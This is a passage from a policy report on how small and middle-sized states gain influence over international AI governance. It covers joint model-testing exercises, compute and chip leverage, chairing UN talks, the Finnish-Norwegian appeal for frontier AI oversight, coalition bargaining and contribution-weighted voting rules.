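| Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The counts include leading one part of an exercise. The report on the first names only its three leaders.)

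Singapore has about six million people and no frontier developer, yet it led as often as Britain did. Neither size nor wealth explains the rest of the table very well, since Canada, like Kenya, has no recorded model runs. Canada translated and checked answers in Cantonese and Farsi. It may have preferred that job, but Adan and colleagues say this cannot be determined from the documents. The reports may also describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's.

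Kenya's part grew between the second and third exercises. At first it only checked and analysed answers in Kiswahili. In the third it also wrote ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and was one of only two members outside the leadership to contribute new tasks. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own method. Adan and colleagues call Kenya's share "content authority", meaning that Kenya supplied material within rules that others set.

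The automated judges disagreed with human reviewers most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya was therefore well placed to notice some of the worst scoring errors, but it had little control over the scoring.

It is harder to show that the exercises changed what the network recommends. Its first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), builds "most notably" on an American text, NIST AI 800-2. The document also lists Singapore's testing software, Moonshot, alongside Britain's Inspect as a source of ready-made tests, and refers readers to a Singaporean guide for more detail on business objectives. Its advice to check automated scores against human judgement fits what the joint tests found, but many evaluators would have recommended this anyway.

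The guidance does not cover tests of AI agents, so Kenya's fraud tasks could not have had much influence on it. AISI says the members plan to work on agents next.

### Singapore's tools and texts

Singapore has spent more on this kind of contribution than most small states could. In late 2024 its media authority and the American non-profit Humane Intelligence ran an exercise in which people tried to get AI models to produce harmful answers. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes it as the first multilingual exercise of its kind to focus on Asia-Pacific, with a method that other governments can reuse. The exercise covered ten languages and nine countries, according to *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026).

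Singapore can't gain much leverage by threatening to withdraw Moonshot, because anyone can download the software and keep using it, and Inspect does much of the same work. Singapore has influence without such a threat because people adopt its choices. An evaluator who starts from Moonshot begins with tests that Singapore selected, and institutes checked answers in the 2025 language exercise using a guide that Singapore wrote.

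The Singapore Consensus of May 2025 lists research priorities in AI safety, such as measuring dangerous capabilities and keeping control of systems after release. It grew out of a meeting in Singapore of more than 100 researchers, including people from American AI companies and Chinese universities. None of them signed for a government, which probably made agreement easier but also means that no government has to act on the priorities.

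Singapore also launched the AI Playbook for Small States with Rwanda. The Playbook compiles AI strategies from members of the Forum of Small States, a UN grouping that Singapore founded. RSIS's *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025), a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore, presents this work as a way for Singapore to shape norms as an inclusive convenor. The Playbook probably makes Singapore an obvious first contact for officials elsewhere who are writing their first AI strategy, but RSIS gives no evidence on whether any of them changed a policy because of it.

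### Lending staff

A government can also lend staff to an international body. The European Commission takes national officials on secondment, including some from Norway, while their governments keep paying them. These officials are supposed to serve only the Commission while they are there, but they return home knowing how it drafts rules and whom to contact about them.

Other members may object if only rich countries can afford to lend staff. In the 1990s wealthy states lent the UN's peacekeeping department more than a hundred military officers free of charge. Developing countries, which were supplying a growing share of the troops, complained that the loans gave rich states too many places at headquarters. In 1997 the General Assembly told the Secretary-General to phase them out. A donor to a small AI secretariat could avoid some of this resentment by paying for an expert from a poorer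 country as well as sending its own. The Netherlands has done this with junior posts at the UN.

Secondment is also harder on a state with few experts. Adan and colleagues count four Kenyans and twelve Singaporeans who co-wrote the report on the language exercise. If one of the four Kenyans left for a two-year post abroad, Kenya would lose a quarter of that team.

### Computing power, energy and sites

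Computing power is more interchangeable than expertise, because an hour on a Finnish supercomputer is worth much the same as an hour on a rented American one. Finland hosts LUMI and Switzerland hosts Alps, two of the world's most powerful supercomputers, according to RSIS. Offering time on them gives the two countries influence mainly over people who cannot rent an equivalent.

Some AI evaluations need little computing power. Adan and colleagues examined twelve AI evaluation projects concerning Africa. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, used high-end chips for about 20 hours in a study of speech recognition. Renting them for that time would cost perhaps a hundred dollars. A team in Barcelona used a single ordinary graphics card to test a model on ultrasound scans from five African countries. Hospitals in those countries collected the scans but took no part in the design or analysis, and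 lack of hardware can't have been the reason.

Duration is often a bigger problem. Technology companies give researchers free computing credits, but Adan and colleagues found no company programme with long-term access that renews automatically. A Swiss or Finnish promise of five years' computing time, together with training, would therefore offer something scarce. (Some shared machines, LUMI among them, divide part of their time according to what each country paid.)

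Supplying electricity and land for data centres gives a state a different kind of leverage, which changes over time. The economist Raymond Vernon described the pattern in 1971, mainly for mines and oil fields. Before a company invests, it can make governments compete for the project, but once it has sunk its money into a site, the host government can ask for more. Data centres fit this pattern only partly. The building and its power connection cannot move, but the chips go out of date within several years, and the company can put their replacements elsewhere.

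This leverage also applies to a company, so a host government would have to convert it into influence over an international body, for instance by granting a permit only if the operator sets aside computing time for an international testing programme. It could insist on this most easily if few other places had power to spare.

A country can gain from offering a site even if another is chosen. In 2005 Japan gave up its bid to host ITER, an international fusion reactor, and agreed that the EU would host it in France. In return Japan got a fifth of the staff posts while paying about a tenth of the construction cost, and the EU backed a Japanese director-general. Japan could ask for these terms because its site was a serious contender and the deadlock was delaying the project.

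### The Netherlands and chip-making machines

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. No country could easily replace it, so the Netherlands seems to be the clearest example of a smaller state with influence over AI.

So far Dutch governments have mostly used that control in ways Washington wanted. In 2019, under American pressure, the government let a licence to ship one of these machines to China expire, and in 2023 it began to require licences for some older models. That October the United States extended its export rules to two more models. The Dutch government introduced its own licensing for them in 2024, so that ASML would apply for licences in The Hague instead of Washington. When the United States tightened its rules again in December 2024, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which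 had their own controls.

The Netherlands gained a say over its exports of chipmaking machines, but it is much less clear that it gained one over AI governance. The EU represents it in the network of testing institutes, while Kenya, which makes no such machines, has its own seat.

One reason may be that ASML also depends on the United States, where it makes the light sources for its most advanced machines. This lets the United States block sales. Cutting off a customer also encourages that customer to find a replacement. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of such a machine, though it had not yet produced working chips.

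China can retaliate as well. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government issued an order taking control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, European carmakers warned of production stoppages, and the Dutch government suspended the order within two months.

### Certifying AI between Washington and Beijing

Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that countries between the United States and China can gain influence by vouching for AI systems. In Tran's account, even developers cannot fully explain how a large model reaches its answers, and companies and governments have commercial and security reasons to keep models opaque. Regulators therefore rely on procedures such as audits, certificates and disclosure rules, much as drug regulators approve medicines based on trials without fully knowing how the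 medicines work. Whoever runs trusted procedures gains authority. The United States and China cannot verify each other's claims about AI, so a capable third state that both trust could do it for them.

Tran calls such countries "technological swing states" and compares three.

| State | What it has to offer | Strategy | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Memory chips that both powers need | Delaying commitments and hedging | American waivers for Korean chip factories in China |
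| Singapore | Data centres, cables and respected procedures | Working with each power on selected subjects | Industry groups' use of its AI governance framework |
| India | Ties to both American-led groups and developing countries | Reframing the debate and translating norms | Language on development at the 2023 G20 summit |

The three countries depend on quite different assets. South Korea's factories are expensive to move, so it benefits from delaying choices it could not reverse. Singapore's software and rules cost less to change, so it can commit itself earlier. India has less to certify but can influence which goals other governments treat as legitimate.

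In none of the three cases, however, did a state certify one power's AI to the other. Tran names no certifier that both Washington and Beijing have accepted. South Korea mainly bargained over exports, and some of its gains did not last. Washington withdrew the standing waivers in August 2025 and replaced them with yearly approvals. It had already scrapped an export framework, under which Tran says South Korea had won trusted status, before the framework took effect. Tran presents the paper as an initial exploration and does not claim that the three governments followed a deliberate strategy.

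The two powers might want an outside certifier because each keeps its most capable models secret. But a certifier would need to see those models, or at least test them thoroughly, and the same secrecy gives both governments a reason to refuse. Without that access, the certifier could still check paperwork and safety procedures, but a government worried about its rival's hidden capabilities would learn little from this.

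Nuclear test monitoring is a partial precedent. In 1976 Sweden proposed an international group of scientists to work out how to detect underground tests by seismology, and Swedish and Norwegian experts did much to lead it. The group's work fed into the monitoring system of the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests. The United States and China signed the treaty and host monitoring stations, although neither has ratified it. The treaty organisation supplies the data, but each government judges for itself whether an explosion was a nuclear test.

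A similar division of labour seems more plausible for AI than a Singaporean certificate that binds both the United States and China. A third state could host tests, keep the test questions secret or publish results, and leave the verdict to others. Singapore has some of the relationships it would need, since it hosts large technology firms from both countries. But it belongs to a testing network that includes the United States and not China, and the incident channel that the two presidents agreed on in September is bilateral.

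### Who controls access to the models

A state that offers testing usually depends on companies in the countries it hopes to influence for access to their models. Singapore's first two joint exercises avoided this because they used models that anyone could download. The leading American models are mostly closed, and their developers decide who may examine them and how closely. Evaluators who see only a model's answers cannot check for some dangerous properties. They may also worry about losing access if they publish an embarrassing finding.

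RSIS quotes an AI developer in the region who asked, "What if the Western powers decide to turn their models off?" A testing institute that relies on American chips and rented American computing could also be cut off. A smaller state can reduce this risk by using several suppliers and keeping its own copies of open models, but it will still struggle to test the newest closed systems without permission.

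A smaller state can at least bargain over its role in a joint test. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant lead one category of harm, including the scoring, and get direct access to the models on written terms that last several years. They also want participants to be free to publish separately and keep using the data and tools they helped build. By these standards, Kenya did only moderately well in the third exercise. It contributed tasks and shared credit for the report, but there is no record that it could run the tests itself or repeat them later.

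Since the network is turning to agents next, Kenya has a fairly good opening. It has already written agent tests on frauds that it knows better than most other members. It could offer new tests on condition that its own staff run and score them.

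## Using the position: chairing, drafting, coalitions and trading support

A state that already has a seat can use it in ways that take little more than its diplomats' time. It can chair talks, write first drafts, join forces with other states, or trade its support on one subject for theirs on another. For example, if a Kenyan official chaired the talks on the network's guidance for agents, or wrote the first draft, Kenya might get better terms for its testers without offering any new tests.

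### What a chair controls

The political scientist Jonas Tallberg explains in *The Power of the Chair* (2010) why governments let one person run a negotiation. Without a chair, they put forward more proposals than they can discuss, and each hides the concessions it would make, so they can miss a deal that all of them would prefer to no deal. A chair manages the agenda, looks for a compromise and speaks for the group to outsiders. The job gives the chair control over procedure and private knowledge of how far each government will go.

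Suppose the members of a testing body are deciding how many languages a test must cover. Countries with many languages will refuse anything below 5, and countries with small laboratories will refuse anything above 20. Both groups tell the chair their limits but don't admit them in open session. A delegate who wants wide coverage and doesn't know the upper limit might propose 12 to be safe, while a chair who wants the same thing can propose 18 and expect it to pass. The chair still cannot get 25, because the members have to agree.

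Tallberg found that chairs use these advantages for their own countries as well as for the group. Other governments put up with some favouritism when the chair rotates, since each will get a turn. Some statistical support comes from the EU, where a different government chairs most meetings of the Council of Ministers every six months. Robert Thomson compared governments' preferences with the laws they adopted, and reported in 2008 that the laws were closer to the position of whichever state held the chair when they were adopted.

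Finland used its first presidency of the Council of the EU, in 1999, to put the "Northern Dimension" on the agenda, a policy on cooperation with Russia and the Baltic region that it had proposed two years earlier. By the end of its six months, EU leaders had asked the Commission for an action plan.

A chair who writes the text under discussion has even more control. At the UN's law of the sea conference in 1975, delegates had so many competing proposals that the conference president asked the chairs of the three main committees to write one text each. Reynaldo Galindo Pohl of El Salvador wrote the part on coastal waters, which would give coastal states control of fishing and seabed resources out to 200 nautical miles. From then on, a government that disliked a clause had to find support for changing it. Many governments already favoured such a zone, though, so Galindo Pohl was partly recording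 an emerging deal.

Chairs can also go too far. In 1977 Paul Engo of Cameroon, who chaired the committee on deep-sea mining, issued a text that departed from a compromise reached in informal talks under a Norwegian minister. The American negotiator rejected it, and delegates spent years on revisions. When Denmark hosted the 2009 climate summit in Copenhagen, someone leaked a draft that the Danes had shown to only a few governments, and many developing countries concluded that Denmark was working for the rich ones. After that, delegates had less reason to tell the Danes what they would accept.

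### El Salvador and Estonia at the UN Dialogue

The President of the General Assembly appointed two UN ambassadors, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, to chair the first round of the Global Dialogue, according to the United Nations. They had a fair amount of freedom to shape the programme. The Assembly's resolution had listed themes ranging from capacity-building to open-source software, and in spring 2026 the co-chairs proposed grouping them into clusters for the Geneva sessions. A submission from CCG, an Indian research centre, and GNI, a digital rights coalition, supported the grouping (CCG and GNI, 2026). Campaigners also lobbied the co-chairs directly. In April several organisations sent them recommendations on procedure, which were published as Derechos Digitales' *Multistakeholder Participation in the United Nations Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence*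 (2026).

During the meeting, the organisers described the thematic sessions as a source of ideas "for consideration in the Co-Chairs' summary", according to United Nations transcripts. Ministers could make points in Geneva, but the co-chairs, López and Tammsaar, decided which ones went into the summary.

They published that 18-page summary on 8 September. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a page by the UN's digital office (ODET), sets out the four areas in which the co-chairs saw governments and others converging. The table compares these areas with earlier requests, most of which come from the consultations before Geneva. Those consultations drew more than 1,500 written submissions, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026).

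| Request | Treatment in the four areas |
|---|---|
| Capacity-building, which governments ranked first | Prominent in two of the four |
| Safety, which most other groups ranked first | No area of its own; the co-chairs mention weighing AI's opportunities against its risks |
| A process that continues after July, in over 500 submissions | Praise for the UN as a "distinctive convening platform" |
| Money for computing power, data and skills | "Sustained investment" is essential, with no sum and no payer |

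The co-chairs' list is closer to the governments' priorities than to anyone else's. El Salvador and Estonia probably deserve little credit for this, because almost any chair would have listened most to governments in a process that governments control. Zambia's complaint about funding in November suggests that the line on investment had achieved little by then.

Before the meeting, Tammsaar said that it should spark "AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the 1945 conference that founded the UN, and called for safety by design and meaningful human oversight. Neither phrase appears in the four areas. A chair who pushes a national priority risks losing the trust the job depends on, so Estonia may have had less freedom to argue for safety than it would have had as an ordinary participant.

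Joris de Mooij writes in the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) that including every country gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but also makes it hard to get beyond the lowest common denominator. He notes that protecting children from harm was one of the themes that stood out in the summary. Nearly every government can support that, including those that disagree about the rest of AI policy.

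The chairs did gain something for their own countries. El Salvador's vice-president met Estonia's president during the Dialogue, presented his country's digital health platform and its work with Google, and agreed to closer cooperation, according to Infobae's *El Salvador y Estonia reafirman su compromiso de cooperación bilateral en innovación* (2026). El Salvador had no comparable reputation in AI governance before, and officials in other countries now have a reason to know its ambassador.

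Chairing the dialogue took considerable work. "It's not easy to organize something for the first time," López told delegates, according to the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. At ten minutes each, reading 1,500 submissions would take one person 250 hours, or more than six working weeks. UN staff could do much of that reading, but the chairs also had to consult governments for months beforehand and spend two months afterwards writing the summary.

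Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will have a stronger means of influence when they chair the second session on 3 and 4 May 2027, because they have to look for "common understandings" on priority areas. If they circulate a draft early, other governments will have to argue for changes to it, as governments did with Galindo Pohl's text.

### Writing the first draft: the Finnish and Norwegian call

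A government doesn't have to chair a body to draft for it. On 21 September 2026, the day before world leaders began their speeches at the General Assembly, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a one-page appeal. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has three demands:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment, and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
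- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region can get scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

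Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The signatories agreed only to explore the idea, and did not define the thresholds or say who would verify anything. This made the appeal easier to sign but less useful as a plan.

Twenty-two leaders from twenty countries and the European Commission signed at the launch, including the heads of government of Australia, Canada, Germany and Singapore and the presidents of Kenya and South Africa. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out. Brazil, India, Japan and Sweden did not sign either. By late November the number of states had grown to 32. But the United States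 would have to drop its opposition to global governance of AI before it could sign the third demand.

Matthias Spielkamp, director of the German organisation AlgorithmWatch, thought the appeal was too slow because a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He wanted the EU and the United States to enforce existing laws, with prison sentences or fines in the billions. That could work faster, but Norway and most of the other signatories cannot enforce laws this way themselves, because the companies and their executives are mostly in the United States.

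On the day of the launch, UN Secretary-General Guterres welcomed the appeal and repeated its third demand almost word for word, as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). This is the most direct effect of the two Nordic governments' drafting, though Guterres had wanted more international oversight of AI for years and needed little persuading.

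On 9 November President Macron of France gathered about fifty people in Paris, including leaders from Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone, the US Treasury secretary, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Six governments and ten AI companies signed the declaration that ended the meeting, the Paris Call. Five of the six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) had signed the September appeal, and France was the sixth. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

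The companies in Paris promised some of what the first demand asks for. They agreed to disclose known risks, set up ways of shutting systems down, and make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate their models. Governments and companies also agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a shared public repository and to build on the work of the network of testing institutes. On the institution, they promised only to study a dedicated mechanism for cooperation. Nobody has explained how the commitments will be enforced.

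It is hard to say how much of this Finland and Norway caused, because Macron had been talking to AI companies since the G7 summit in June, three months before the appeal. The two governments had at least shown that a group of middle-sized states was willing to sign something, and they were present when the companies made their promises.

Similar wording can also mislead. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all of AI's risks alone. The co-chairs of the UN Dialogue had written nearly the same in September. Diplomats have used that sentence about many subjects, so the overlap is weak evidence of copying.

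Three days after the Paris meeting, Britain and Norway agreed to look for ways their AI governance initiatives could support each other. Britain had not signed the September appeal at its launch. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* includes plans to share methods for testing AI systems. Norway will also make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). On 1 December EU ministers called for a global agreement on AI safety, but UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact* links their call to new warnings from Anthropic and doesn't mention the Nordic appeal.

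In early December the institution was still a proposal. The appeal remains open for signature, and its sponsors could turn the third demand into a draft resolution for the General Assembly. They would then have to decide which thresholds to include, and would probably lose the support of some of the 32 states by doing so.

### Small islands in the climate talks

Small states' longest record of bargaining as a group is in climate diplomacy. The Alliance of Small Island States formed in 1990, when governments were preparing to negotiate the first climate treaty. Its 39 members have less than 1 percent of the world's people but close to a fifth of the votes in the UN. They emit very little, so they had almost no emission cuts to offer.

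The Alliance did much of its best work by drafting early. In 1994 it submitted the first draft of a protocol with binding targets, which would have made industrialised countries cut their carbon dioxide emissions to 20 percent below 1990 levels by 2005. The Kyoto Protocol, which governments adopted three years later, had binding targets, as the islands wanted, but the average cut was about 5 percent by 2012, and the United States never ratified it.

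The islands had to wait longer for money. In 1991 Vanuatu proposed, on their behalf, an international insurance pool through which industrialised countries would pay for damage from rising seas. Negotiators left it out of the 1992 treaty. Governments did not agree to set up a fund for loss and damage until 2022, and donors pledged less than $1 billion in its first years.

The small island states' best-known success is the temperature goal in the 2015 Paris Agreement. Most large states had settled on a limit of 2°C above pre-industrial levels. The islands campaigned for 1.5°C, and the agreement commits governments to "pursuing efforts" towards it. Tony de Brum, the Marshall Islands minister who took the case on shipping emissions to London that year, helped assemble the High Ambition Coalition, a wider group that the EU and the United States joined. The United States also wanted a guarantee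 that the agreement's article on loss and damage would not create legal liability, and the accompanying decision includes one.

The islands have therefore changed texts repeatedly, and without them the 1.5°C goal would probably not be in the agreement. They have had much less effect on what large emitters do. The year 2024 was the first to average more than 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels, although a single year doesn't breach a long-term goal. An AI coalition modelled on the Alliance could likewise expect fairly good results on wording and poor ones on the conduct of companies in California.

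Lawyers from a small centre in London also advised the Alliance's members from the beginning, and some sat on national delegations. A group of states with few AI specialists could similarly borrow people from universities, though it would have to make sure that the advisers' priorities did not replace its own.

Outside help doesn't solve every problem caused by having few delegates. At the 2023 climate summit in Dubai, the chair declared the main decision adopted while the island delegations were still coordinating their position elsewhere. Samoa's negotiator told the hall afterwards that the island delegations had not been in the room.

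### African and other developing states on AI

The Group of 77 is the largest coalition that speaks jointly on AI, but it got only part of what it wanted in the talks on the UN's scientific panel. Its members mostly agree on capacity-building, and the co-chairs' summary of the Dialogue reflects this agreement.

They agree much less about frontier AI, as speeches at the UN in September showed (Jahangir and Hendrix, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, 2026). Kashim Shettima, Nigeria's vice-president, refused to "surrender our technological future to paranoia". Pakistan's foreign minister took seriously the calls to slow frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Türkiye's president wanted a UN convention on AI. Argentina's president opposed any regulation in advance.

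African governments were divided too. Kenya and South Africa signed the Nordic appeal, while Nigeria put the opportunities first. In November Burkina Faso co-sponsored the Russian draft resolution, while Zambia abstained. The African Union has had a continental AI strategy since 2024, but its members have not yet bargained over frontier AI as a group. Their critical minerals could be a starting point. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, linked these minerals to Africa's claim to a say over AI, and Judith Suminwa Tuluka, prime minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, mentioned cobalt. Congo mines more than two-thirds of the world's cobalt and began to limit exports in 2025. Chip factories use little cobalt, however, so Congo would have more leverage over battery makers than over AI developers.

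A common position can also make compromise harder. The 2005 campaign by Brazil, Germany, India and Japan for permanent seats on the Security Council needed African votes. The African Union had agreed that new permanent members must have a veto, which the four were ready to give up. African leaders met that August and kept their demand, so the two groups never merged their proposals, and Africa still has no permanent seat. A spokesman for more than fifty governments can seldom accept a compromise on the spot, because they may have different reasons for supporting the original demand.

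The Nordic appeal seems to have been written with developing countries' worries in mind. It includes a promise not to widen the gap in access to AI's benefits, and its second demand covers expertise for every region. This probably made it easier for Kenya and South Africa to sign. It also gives both countries something specific to hold Finland and Norway to.

### How small delegations perform

Most studies that measure small states' performance are about the UN and the EU. Diana Panke's *Unequal Actors in Equalising Institutions* (2013) examines which states take an active part in UN General Assembly negotiations. Each state has one vote, but those with small and poorly funded missions spoke and proposed changes less often. They did better when they chose a few priorities and worked through regional groups.

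The UN General Assembly adopts more than 300 resolutions a year, and a mission with four diplomats cannot put one person in each of the Assembly's six main committees. If the mission tries to follow everything, it will mostly react to finished drafts. It may do better to follow AI closely and let its regional group handle most other subjects.

Researchers have measured bargaining success more precisely in the EU's Council of Ministers. For each disputed point, experts placed every government's preferred outcome and the final law on a scale from 0 to 100. The closer the law is to a government's position, the greater that government's success. Stefanie Bailer (2004) found that votes and economic size helped only on some subjects, while moderate positions and support from the Commission helped more widely. Javier Arregui and Robert Thomson (2009) found only modest differences between countries,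 with no general advantage for large ones. Jonathan Golub (2012) found that some small states did better than France and Germany.

This is encouraging for small states, but bargaining success on this scale isn't the same as influence. Suppose Luxembourg wants 50, most governments want between 45 and 55, and Germany wants 90. If the law ends up at 55, Luxembourg misses its goal by 5 points and Germany by 35. Yet Germany may have moved the law from 50 to 55 while Luxembourg said nothing.

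The EU is also a favourable setting because the same governments meet every week for decades, the Commission writes the proposals, and member states can't easily take a subject to another forum. The United States can leave an AI negotiation much more easily than Germany can leave the Council. Panke's evidence on the General Assembly is probably a better guide to the UN Dialogue, while the EU evidence is probably a better guide to a small group whose members work together repeatedly, such as the network of testing institutes.

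### Trading votes for votes, and votes for money

Two governments can both gain if each supports the other on a subject it cares less about. For example, in a hypothetical committee of five states that decides by majority, Kenya and Ghana want a paragraph on testing in African languages, and Estonia and Norway want one on reporting AI incidents. Chile opposes both because of the cost. If each state votes only for the paragraph it wants, both fail by 3 votes to 2. If Kenya also supports the incident paragraph and Estonia also supports the language one, both pass by 3 to 2.

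Both states have influenced the text. Kenya has used a vote it cared little about to win one it cared about a lot. The others may be worse off. Chile now has to pay for both paragraphs, and Ghana has to accept reporting duties that it voted against. The state that votes first also takes a risk, because the other could change its mind. States usually avoid this by putting both paragraphs into one text and voting once.

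*How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker, 2006) compared the aid countries received while they held one of the Council's temporary seats with the aid they received in other years. While a country held a seat, its American aid rose by 59 percent and its UN aid by 8 percent. For a typical developing country, the American increase was about $16 million a year, or about $45 million in years when the Council dealt with major crises. Aid fell back soon after a country left the Council, which suggests that donors were paying for the seat.

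The two economists measured aid, so they can't show whether it changed any votes. The money may not do a country much good, either. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith (2010) found that, over the four years after election to the Council, members' economies shrank by 3.5 percent relative to those of similar countries that were not elected.

The donor's aim was clearer in the International Whaling Commission. The commission banned commercial whaling in the 1980s, and Japan wanted the ban lifted. Over the following decades a number of small Caribbean, Pacific and African states joined the commission and voted with Japan, although most had no whaling industry. Christian Dippel (2015) found that countries received more Japanese aid when they took the pro-whaling side. Japan denied buying votes. In 2000 Dominica's environment minister, Atherton Martin, resigned over his government's support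 for Japan.

In 2006 the commission met in Saint Kitts and Nevis and voted 33 to 32 for a declaration that the ban was no longer necessary. The declaration had no legal effect, because lifting the ban required a three-quarters majority. Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. The small states that had voted with Japan kept their seats, but their votes were now of very little use to it.

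When a government sells its vote, the buyer gets any influence that vote has on the decision. If Barbados wanted mandatory testing of frontier models but accepted $5 million to oppose it, it would make the rule it wanted less likely. Its Caribbean neighbours might also hesitate to rely on it the next time they needed a common position. Selling does less harm when the government doesn't care about the subject, but it could often trade that vote for support on a subject it does care about.

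Large partners can also punish smaller states for how they vote. In November 1990 Yemen, then a temporary member of the Security Council, voted against authorising force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. An American diplomat told its ambassador that this would be the most expensive "no" vote he ever cast, and the United States soon cut about $70 million in aid. Acting as a group gives some protection, because forty governments are harder to punish than one, but the protection is not complete. In October 2025 the United States threatened all the supporters of a price on shipping emissions at once.

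The risk depends on what a state gets from the larger partner and what it is asked to support. Neither Finland nor Norway receives American aid, although both rely on the United States for defence. Kenya had more to lose when it signed their appeal, since Washington had promised it up to $1.6 billion for health care over five years. The appeal was probably safe to sign because it was one page long and used the word "explore". Voting for a binding rule on American developers would be much riskier, and Kenya would need to know beforehand who would replace the health money.

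## Writing a rule that ties voice to contributions

All these tactics work within an existing voting rule, but the members of a new body also have to write one. Singapore, which contributes far more to the network of AI testing institutes than its size would suggest, might like a rule that gives votes in return for contributions, while Kenya might fear one. Governments have been writing such rules since the 1940s, and how much say small contributors get depends mostly on the details.

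### A floor for small payers

Article XII of the IMF's founding treaty gives each member one vote for every 100,000 special drawing rights (the Fund's unit of account) in its quota, the sum a country contributes as a member. The treaty also divides basic votes equally among the 191 members. These make up 5.502 percent of all votes, or about 0.029 percent per country.

Each IMF member used to get 250 basic votes, as the old wording quoted in the IMF's *Proposed Amendments of the Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund* shows. In 1944 this was generous to small countries. The IMF's *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund* lists Panama's first quota as $0.5 million, which added five votes for a total of 255. The American quota was 5,500 times as large, but the United States had only 109 times as many votes. Over the next sixty years quotas grew while the 250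 stayed the same, and basic votes fell from about 11 percent of the total to about 2 percent. In 2008 members agreed to triple basic votes and fix their share of the total, which the IMF presented as a way to give low-income countries more voice. A small state negotiating a minimum vote in an AI body should ask for a percentage of the total from the start.

The IMF's floor is still low. All 191 countries' basic votes together are fewer than Japan's votes alone.

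The treaty also takes votes away from borrowers when the Fund decides whether to waive its lending conditions or to bar a member from borrowing. In these decisions, a country loses one vote for every 400,000 special drawing rights of net borrowing, and countries whose currencies the Fund has lent gain votes at the same rate. Any change in quotas needs 85 percent of the votes, and the United States holds a little over 16 percent, so it can block a redistribution by itself.

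### Counting members as well as money

The Global Environment Facility (GEF) pays for environmental projects in developing countries, and any UN member can join without contributing. Under GEF's *Amendments to Instrument for the Establishment of a Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2023), its Council must first seek consensus. If that fails, any Council member can demand a vote. The decision then needs support from 60 percent of participating countries, and the countries in favour must together have given 60 percent of total contributions so far.

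The GEF has about 186 participants, so 75 countries that have never paid anything can block a decision that every donor wants. A few of the largest donors can also block a decision. This gives a single small state little power, as with the double majority in the eleven-member example, but developing countries tend to act together at the GEF. EUMETSAT, Europe's weather satellite organisation, protects its smaller members with a similar rule that requires support from half of the member states and from members providing two-thirds of contributions.

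The GEF counts only money that a donor has paid, and it counts that money permanently. A promise therefore earns no votes, but a government that stops paying keeps the votes it earned from past contributions, and a new donor needs many years to catch up.

The GEF's small members also benefit from rules other than its voting rule. Developing countries have 16 of the 32 Council seats, developed countries have 14, and central and eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union have two. Countries share most of these seats in groups, but the person holding a seat can cast each country's vote separately, so a small state doesn't have to follow its group. If any four Council members think a project breaks the rules, the whole Council has to review it. In practice the Council settles nearly everything by consensus, and the voting rule matters mainly because members know what would happen if they didn't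 reach one.

### Votes on the projects a state pays for

The European Space Agency (ESA) lets small contributors choose where most of their money goes. Article V of its convention (United Nations Treaty Series, 1983) divides ESA's work into mandatory activities, in which all members take part, and optional ones, which a member can decline by formal declaration. Members pay for mandatory activities according to national income. Each member has one vote on the Council but cannot vote on a programme it has declined.

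Luxembourg, whose main space business is satellite communications, can therefore concentrate on that and leave crewed spaceflight to others. ESA also gives contracts to each member's companies roughly in proportion to what that member pays. For many governments, these contracts are probably a bigger attraction than the vote.

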